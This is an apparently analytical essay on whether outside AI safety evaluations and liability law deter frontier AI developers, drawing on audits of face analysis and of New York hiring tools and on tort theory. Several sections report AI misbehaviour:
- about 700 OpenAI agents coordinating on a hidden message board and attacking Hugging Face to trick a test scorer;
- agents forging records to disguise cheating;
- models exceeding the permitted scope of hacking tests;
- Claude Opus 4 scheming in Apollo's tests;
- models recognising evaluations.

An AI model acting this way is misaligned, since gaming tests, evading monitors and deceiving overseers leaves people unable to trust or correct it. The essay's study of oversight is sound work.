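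OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that security staff asked all three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full, OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI has not published the details of the breach.

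The researchers deny the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving specifics, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

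Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't share, and a company is entitled to protect its designs. Either way, the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Suppose an engineer knows that a colleague skipped a safety test and wonders whether to tell METR. If the engineer can't tell what the three dismissed employees did wrong, the safest choice is to say nothing. METR then never learns where to look, and its detection rate falls even though its formal access hasn't changed.

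Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni raised a similar concern in a post quoted by CNBC, saying that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. Both have an obvious interest in the dispute, and there is no independent measure of how many employees have become more cautious.

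The three asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's leadership said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The terms for Apollo, published the next month, are fairly clear but restrictive. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

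Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects readers from office rumours, but it also means that an employee outside the approved group can't report a problem to Apollo confidentially. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

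### Are some ties unavoidable?

Very few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked at AI companies or know people there. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Excluding everyone with a friend at OpenAI or Anthropic could leave evaluators who are more independent but find fewer failures.

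For example, suppose an expert with ties to the developer would find a failure 60% of the time and report 80% of the failures they found. The developer would face a 48% chance that a failure is reported. An outsider who reported everything but found failures only 30% of the time would deter the developer less. The outsider would deter more if ties led the expert to suppress more than half of their findings, but nobody has measured how often evaluators suppress findings.

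The scarcity of skilled evaluators is a good reason to accept some who have friends or former jobs at AI developers, with disclosure and recusal where possible. It doesn't justify giving a developer control over publication or limiting a test to four days. Evaluators with scarce skills need more time with a model, because fewer people could find what they missed. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can do some of the work.

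### Do evaluators compete for access?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". Suppose three evaluators insist on 20, 10 and 5 days of access to a model. A developer that considers them interchangeable can choose the one that asks for 5, and the other two must accept fewer days next time or get no access. This competition would lower the detection rate even without fees.

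There is no clear public example of one evaluator accepting worse terms to beat another. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so they aren't direct rivals. But evaluators do accept less than they want. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment covers less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also asked to examine internal incidents.

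Anthropic's three-tier system gives evaluators a further reason to please the developer. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, those in the second can publish without it, and those in the third also get employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with an evaluator that handles dangerous information, but it means SecureBio is judging the work of a company that will decide whether to give it more access and freedom to publish.

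Evaluators gain bargaining power when a developer needs their credibility. A favourable report from METR is valuable to Anthropic partly because METR has criticised the company before, and a more compliant evaluator couldn't offer the same reassurance. Public pressure also seems to help. Anthropic appeared to relax its demands for editorial control between October 5 and 8, according to Reuters. OpenAI's November programme followed months of revelations about its agents, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked the programme to its White House commitments.

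The evaluators have also tried to agree on minimum conditions for their work. In September 2026 they published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If every competent evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer couldn't use competition between them to get weaker terms. But the letter isn't binding, and a developer can still choose an evaluator that didn't sign.

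Reuters reported that, to prevent leaks, the companies have discussed barring a firm embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would weaken evaluators further, because an evaluator with only one frontier client would have more to lose by upsetting it and could no longer compare its safeguards with those of other companies.

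## Have outside evaluations changed what AI developers do?

Evaluators who work on a developer's terms can still do some good if their findings change what the developer does. The developer can disclose a problem, fix it, or delay or cancel the release. Disclosure is usually the least burdensome of these and cancellation the most, so a delayed or cancelled release is better evidence that *S*, the consequence of getting caught, is large.

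The developer may have planned the change anyway, in which case the evaluator deserves little credit. A developer's response to an evaluation also can't show deterrence directly. If a developer takes more care because it expects a strict evaluation, the evaluator finds nothing and there is no response to record. Showing deterrence would require comparing developers that expected an evaluation with similar ones that didn't. The nearest thing to such a comparison predates today's chatbots.

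### Face analysis

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It found that the software made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers chose which companies to test and named them in the published results.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

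Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software was wrong about 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller company, were 6.60% and 22.50%. Overall, both did significantly worse than the companies named in the first audit.

This is good evidence that publicly naming companies led them to fix their software. But Amazon and Kairos were not in the first audit, so there are no earlier figures to show whether they had also improved or had always been worse. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on photographs like those. That would make the improvement look larger than it was for ordinary users. In their 2023 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still struggled to understand the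 real-world impact of such audits.

Frontier evaluators rarely have the advantages that the face-analysis researchers had. Anyone could measure the error rates of face-analysis systems from outside, and customers could see which company had the highest. METR, by contrast, needs a developer's permission to study that developer's internal models, and when it reported on four companies, it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them.

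### New York's compulsory hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

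The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with that law but may still be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

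For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Despite these low numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

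Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

In the 13 distinct published reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, which looks reassuring. One possible reason for the high ratios is that an employer with a bad result can keep it private and hope nobody notices.

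Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 150 women, and the true impact ratio was 0.67 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants with missing data, they found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold.

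The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

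The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Employers had little to fear from the penalties. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. If all 17 potential violations were real and the department's one finding was among them, the department detected about 6% of them. Even if the city imposed the maximum fine every time it found a violation, the expected penalty for a year-long violation would then be about $32,000. An employer that publishes a poor result could attract a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more, so publishing can be more expensive than breaking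 the law by not publishing. Wright and colleagues point out that this gives employers a strong reason not to find out how biased their tools are.

The law created work for auditors, but *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The published data cover too few employers to show whether it has reduced discrimination.

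### Frontier AI developers

Frontier developers have mostly responded to outside evaluations by disclosing or fixing problems. The table starts with the weakest responses.

| Case | Who started it | Developer's response | Credit due to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's hacking tests, 2026 | AISI | OpenAI disclosed the problem | Clear |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, 2026 | Cathedral, uninvited | Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion | Clear for the discovery |
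| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI | Fuller disclosure; OpenAI also tightened its controls and paused some training | Clear for the disclosure, doubtful for the rest |
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other, 2025 | Both companies | Both published the results; OpenAI reported improvements in a newer model | Doubtful for the improvements |
| Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later, corrected version | Partial at most |

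In the simplest case, AISI told OpenAI on August 3, 2026, that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test run on simulated networks. OpenAI then published an account of the incident and promised to bring evaluators, other developers and government institutes together to agree on safer ways of running such tests. AISI deserves the credit for the disclosure because OpenAI learned about the problem from AISI.

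### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and chose which dates the investigators could examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Some of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

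METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

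This told the public much more about the scale of the attack. Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike METR's report. OpenAI's accompanying blog post did quote some, so OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ less than the commentary suggests.

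The investigators also improved the evidence by pointing out gaps in the transcripts. OpenAI had first picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, then supplied a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the investigators' work.

OpenAI's more burdensome responses are harder to attribute to the investigators. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and required automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes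 that the alarm is false.

OpenAI attributes these changes to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's own security system had raised the alarm on July 19, ten days before the investigators arrived. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), so their job did not include recommending or checking these changes. OpenAI would probably have made most of them without METR.

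The agreement did not cover whether people at OpenAI had been careless, which is the question that matters most for deterrence. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how serious this was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner, but no outsider has published an independent finding on why it didn't. If a developer can limit an investigation to what its models did, its managers have less reason to fear it.

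Anthropic's experience shows that a competitor's accident can have as much effect as an outside evaluator. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own models and found that they had broken into the systems of three companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. No outside evaluator had found the break-ins before Anthropic disclosed them.

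### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In the strongest advice from an evaluator on public record, Apollo Research recommended that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. Anthropic had asked Apollo to test whether the model would scheme, meaning pursue a goal by deceiving the people in charge of it. Apollo gave the advice because the model schemed at high rates in these tests. Anthropic published the advice in its Claude 4 system card in May 2025, when it released a later version of the model.

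Anthropic said the behaviour came largely from a problem it already knew about. The early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation. Anthropic had since trained the model further to reduce this. It had not repeated Apollo's exact tests on later versions, but inferred from other tests that it had largely solved the problem.

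Apollo's advice may have made Anthropic take the problem more seriously, and it gave readers information that few developers would volunteer. But Anthropic already had a reason to fix the model, and Apollo did not publicly confirm before the release that the fix had worked. Repeating the same tests on the released model would have shown much more clearly whether it was safer.

### When rivals do the testing

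In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models, relaxing some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, though OpenAI's o3 generally did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. These refusals limited false answers but made the models less useful.

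When the two companies published these results in August, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5, had improved in several of the areas tested, including resistance to misuse. There is no good reason to credit Anthropic with these improvements, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out and must have been developing it when the tests took place.

A competitor has the skill to test a frontier model, but it gains customers if the other company looks unsafe. In this case, each company knew the other was about to publish test results about it, which gave both a reason to be fair but also a reason to soften their criticism.

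Cathedral, a security start-up, had no such agreement with Anthropic. In October 2026 it said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no model weights, source code or conversations were. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

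A start-up can win publicity and clients with a dramatic story about a famous company, so it has a reason to exaggerate, while Anthropic has an equally obvious reason to play the intrusion down. Anthropic's confirmation is the most reliable part of the story because it goes against the company's interest. The case also shows that uninvited testers can find problems without first agreeing to a developer's terms. They can also expose private data, so a system that relied on them would need clear rules about what they may access.

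### Delayed and cancelled releases

There is no clear public case of a frontier developer cancelling a release because of an outside evaluation. Anthropic did not release the early version that Apollo warned about, but that version was still in training, and the finished model came out under the same name.

Delays are almost as hard to attribute. The White House held back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI paused its training after an accident it discovered itself. A developer might delay a model privately after a worrying evaluation and give another reason in public, so the public record probably misses some cases. But evaluators have reason to mention such successes, and developers to advertise their caution, so there would probably be more public evidence if these delays were frequent.

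### Why evaluators miss failures

The Hugging Face incident shows how much a result can depend on what the evaluator tests. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in ten test runs under the internal settings, but one in 1,000 under the public ones. In 100 runs, an evaluator is almost certain to see the problem with the internal settings, but has only about a 10% chance of seeing it with the public ones. An honest evaluator could easily have cleared the public product and missed the danger from the models running inside the company.

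OpenAI had tools to monitor its models' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor could have discovered the missing monitoring by asking which systems the monitors covered, without predicting what the agents would do.

The volume of evidence is another limit. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore relied on AI agents to find the important passages, and warned that the agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had given a misleading account of it. OpenAI gave the investigators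 about $400,000 worth of free use of the model and raised their usage limit tenfold during the work, and an evaluator with less access would have found less.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, and that a test catches 60% of the unsafe ones without raising false alarms. A model that passes still has a 29% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise half of the tests and behave well in those, the detection rate falls to 30% and the chance that a passing model is unsafe rises to 41%. Passing is then much weaker evidence of safety, though failing remains informative because a model has no obvious reason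 to fake bad behaviour.

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents on the message board wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they tried to disguise it instead of stopping. More than 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained false records that agents had deliberately created, although all the false records it found were small, obvious experiments. If later models do this well, evaluators will need records that the models can't alter.

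Competition between auditors may not do much to stop models from recognising when they are being tested. It would give evaluators a reason to make their tests more realistic, but the hardest tests to recognise would use real records of how a model behaves at work, and only the developer can provide those records.

### The gap in the evidence on competition

No study isolates the effect of competition among AI auditors on what developers do. In the face-analysis case, one group of researchers tested several companies, so the comparison is about public naming, not rivalry between auditors. METR and Redwood worked together on the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo worked alone when it tested Claude Opus 4 for scheming, but there is no similar model tested by several competing evaluators to compare it with.

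New York's hiring audits offer the best chance of such a study, because the law lets employers choose among competing auditors. Gerchick and colleagues have published a dataset that records each audit's auditor, employer and results. Researchers could use it to check whether employers got better results after changing auditors, or whether some auditors consistently reported higher impact ratios for similar tools. But they would see only the audits that employers chose to publish, so to find out whether competition made auditors more lenient, they would also need the unpublished audits and independent repeats of some of the tests.

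## How well does liability after harm deter, compared with auditing before it?

A developer that passes its audits may still have to pay for the harm its model causes. This liability can make a developer careful without anyone inspecting its models. It should work fairly well for harms that victims can prove and the developer can afford. It works badly for catastrophes that would cost more than any company could pay, so audits can add the most deterrence there.

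### Negligence and strict liability

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the two basic liability rules. Under negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less care than the courts require, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

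Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and $100 million of extra safety work would halve that chance. The work would reduce expected harm by 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so it is worth doing.

If the developer could pay any amount and courts always held it responsible, either rule would give it enough reason to do the work. Under strict liability, the work would reduce its expected damages from $500 million to $250 million, saving more than the work costs. Under negligence, a well-informed court would find the developer careless if it skipped such worthwhile work, so doing the work would reduce its expected damages from $500 million to nothing.

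Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only the harm and who caused it, but under negligence it must also work out how much care the developer should have taken and how much it did take.

Negligence liability also allows too much risky activity. Suppose a model would earn its developer $200 million, benefit nobody else, and cause $250 million in expected harm even after safety work costing $100 million. Society would be better off without it. Under negligence, the developer could do the safety work, release the model and keep $100 million, because it wouldn't be liable for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $150 million, so it wouldn't release the model.

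American law holds manufacturers strictly liable for only some product defects. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that influential 1998 guidance has judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. A model's dangerous behaviour is presumably more like a bad design than a manufacturing fault.

### Who knows more about the risk

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four criteria for choosing between damages and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. An audit resembles a rule set in advance because the auditor judges the developer's conduct before any harm occurs.

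The first test mostly favours liability. A developer knows far more about its models than an evaluator who has had four days with them. If its engineers know a cheap way to halve a risk, the threat of damages gives them a reason to use it, even if no auditor has heard of it. A common standard can't take account of what each developer knows about its own risks. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all, and the safer firms spend too much on care while the more dangerous ones spend too little.

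Liability also covers harms that no auditor anticipated. Few evaluators would have thought to test for anything like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, but under strict liability a developer would owe damages for such an attack even if nobody had foreseen it. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to look for new dangers, whereas an audit gives them a reason to look for the dangers it tests for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that negligence liability has less of this effect because it requires only well-established safety practices.

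Strict liability does not require anyone to agree on a safety standard in advance, which matters because competent evaluators of AI systems disagree about how to test for the worst dangers. Negligence does require a standard, but a court can set it after the harm, when it knows what went wrong.

Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information. The judge in a case brought by a group of US states against Meta over harm to children ordered the company to hand over data linking internal documents to particular people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness* (2026). METR and other evaluators, by contrast, see mainly what a developer has agreed to show them.

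But liability depends on the developer's estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, it will expect the safety work to prevent only $25 million in harm, and it won't spend $100 million on that work even if the courts work perfectly. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, since the companies that release models fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. An auditor who works with several developers, or a government that knows which groups are trying to make weapons, might have a better estimate. In Shavell's model, rules set in advance work better than liability when firms badly underestimate a risk that the regulator understands.

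### Whether the developer could pay

Now suppose that the developer in the example can pay at most $10 billion. If it causes $50 billion in harm, it still loses only $10 billion. This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) analysed it in *The Judgment Proof Problem* with a model of firms and individuals whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. In this model, they take too little care and engage in too many risky activities.

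Suppose also that a court would hold the developer liable only 40% of the time. In Shavell's model, a firm facing strict liability multiplies its chance of having to pay by the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. The developer therefore treats a $50 billion disaster as a $4 billion cost, which is 40% of its $10 billion in assets. The safety work saves the developer 0.5% of that $4 billion, or $20 million. Since the work costs $100 million, the developer skips it, even though it is worth $250 million to society.

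Switching to a negligence rule would help a little. A developer that did the work would owe nothing, so the work would save it the whole $40 million it would otherwise expect to pay. But negligence is harder to prove, and if the chance of being held liable fell from 40% to 20%, the saving would be back to $20 million.

How much a developer can pay varies a lot. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes companies that sell AI legal help as a classic case of the judgment-proof problem, because many of them are young and have little money. By contrast, in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A frontier developer might be able to pay more than the $10 billion in the example, but it could shield its assets by moving risky work into a separate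 company that owns very little.

Greater wealth wouldn't solve the problem for the largest risks. In the example, the developer would need $50 billion in assets to break even on the safety work. If the possible harm is a pandemic that costs trillions, no developer has nearly enough assets, and the courts that would award the damages might not be working normally.

### Whether it would escape a lawsuit

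A company can escape liability if nobody can trace the harm to it, if the harm appears years later, or if each of many victims has lost too little to sue. All three are common with pollution. AI harms might be easier to trace, as Weil argues, since they are likely to be more concentrated and developers may have records of what their models did. The parents of a teenager who died can read his conversations with a chatbot, whereas cancer patients usually can't tell which factory's chemicals made them ill.

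Tracing the harm doesn't prove that the developer was at fault. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) reports that many legal scholars expect negligence and product defects to be nearly impossible to prove for AI, because nobody can see how a model reached its decision. They therefore prefer strict liability, but Geistfeld thinks their argument neglects insurance. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would apply strict liability selectively, depending on who can reduce and insure the risk that remains. The provider of an AI financial adviser, for instance, shouldn't have to compensate clients whenever the stock market falls.

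Some harms have no victim who could win in court. In Weil's example, a company releases a model's weights, Chinese developers use them to catch up, and their progress pushes OpenAI to release a dangerous model too soon. No court would make the first company pay for the harm OpenAI's model causes.

When injurers sometimes escape liability, the standard remedy is to raise damages. If courts hold a company liable 40% of the time, they can divide the harm by 0.4, so that on average the company pays for all of it. In the example, damages would rise to $125 billion, but a developer with $10 billion would still lose only $10 billion. The remedy works in full only for harms of up to $4 billion, since $4 billion divided by 0.4 is $10 billion.

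### What each system costs to run

People usually argue that liability is cheaper than auditing because it costs nothing to administer unless somebody gets hurt, while auditors have to examine careful companies as well as careless ones. But according to Shavell, when victims do sue, a number of estimates put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

In the example, the careless developer expects to pay $40 million in damages. At a dollar of legal costs per dollar of damages, the expected legal costs are another $40 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a demanding audit costs several million dollars a year. This comparison is biased in favor of audits, because lawyers in a $10 billion case would probably cost much less per dollar of damages, and because the audit estimates leave out the cost of delaying a release. Still, liability's cost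 advantage seems doubtful for rare, enormous risks. It is more convincing for everyday harms, where careful developers can mostly avoid being sued.

### What an audit has to add

The safety work costs the developer $100 million and saves it $20 million in damages, so the work is worthwhile only if skipping it raises the developer's expected loss from an audit by more than $80 million. If failing the audit costs the developer $200 million, for instance through a delayed release, the audit has to catch more than 40% of developers who skip the work. If it also wrongly fails 10% of careful developers, it has to catch more than 50%.

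The table shows how this depends on the strength of liability. It assumes strict liability and no false alarms.

| Liability | What the safety work saves the developer | Expected loss the audit must threaten | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Over $100 million | Over 50% |
| 40% chance of paying, up to $10 billion | $20 million | Over $80 million | Over 40% |
| Certain to pay, up to $10 billion | $50 million | Over $50 million | Over 25% |
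| 40% chance of paying the full $50 billion | $100 million | Anything above zero | Anything above zero |
| Certain to pay the full $50 billion | $250 million | None | None |

Even if a developer were certain to pay as much as it could for the harm it caused, liability alone would not deter enough. Legal reforms that only make AI cases easier to win would therefore still leave audits to do half the work of deterring harm.

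### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that a catastrophe could have happened. Courts would award punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, for the risk the developer had taken.

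In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury concludes that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk amounts to $2 billion in expected harm, so each participant receives another $20 million.

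This could close the gap in the worked example, but only if the awards were larger than Weil's method gives. Suppose the developer also has a 10% chance of a near miss, and the safety work halves that chance too. By the method of the clinical trial, a careless developer held liable for a near miss would owe 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, and a careful one would owe half as much. With a 40% chance of being held liable, the careless developer would expect to pay $20 million and the careful one $5 million. The safety work would save only another $15 million, well short of the missing $80 million.

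The damages also have to be large enough to make up for the times when carelessness doesn't lead to a near miss or the lawsuit fails. To close the gap, a near miss would have to cost the developer more than $4 billion, which it could pay. If near misses are rarer, the amount rises quickly. Once a careless developer's chance of a near miss is below 4%, even taking all of its $10 billion isn't enough.

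Weil concedes that his approach fails if such warnings are unlikely. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a filter could stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice but do nothing about a model that waits to cause harm until it has more power. Courts could award the largest damages where the same precaution would have reduced both risks, but they would have to know which precautions do that.

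The law is also an obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few AI cases are likely to involve. They are also reluctant to award many times the victims' losses, and the participants in Weil's example get 200 times their losses. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change these rules, but prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they act.

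Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury makes it after a failure has revealed something about the system. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulators would do better, but a jury's estimate deters developers only if they can roughly predict it. If one jury might put the chance at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the award in Weil's example would be $2 billion or $20 million, and an optimistic developer would plan for the smaller figure.

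Weil's 2024 commentary replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Weil argues that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research whose benefits go to other people. He admits that damages would work poorly against developers in countries whose courts don't enforce American judgments.

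### Evidence from other industries

Environmental damage provides some of the best evidence on whether a company's ability to pay affects its care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability strongly support the judgment-proof effect, in which companies that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause take less care to prevent it. It also reports that requiring companies to carry insurance can improve outcomes.

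This is indirect evidence that liability deters companies that can pay. If the threat of damages deterred no one, companies with few assets would have no reason to behave worse than rich ones. The evidence doesn't show how strong the effect is. Pollution is also in some ways an easier case than AI, because the dangers of a leaking chemical tank are well known. Frontier AI has had too few disasters for a similar study.

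The lawsuits against Meta show how slowly liability can work. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against the company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In March 2026, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta. In August, the judge added more than $500 million and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users, the Los Angeles Times reported. Meta appealed.

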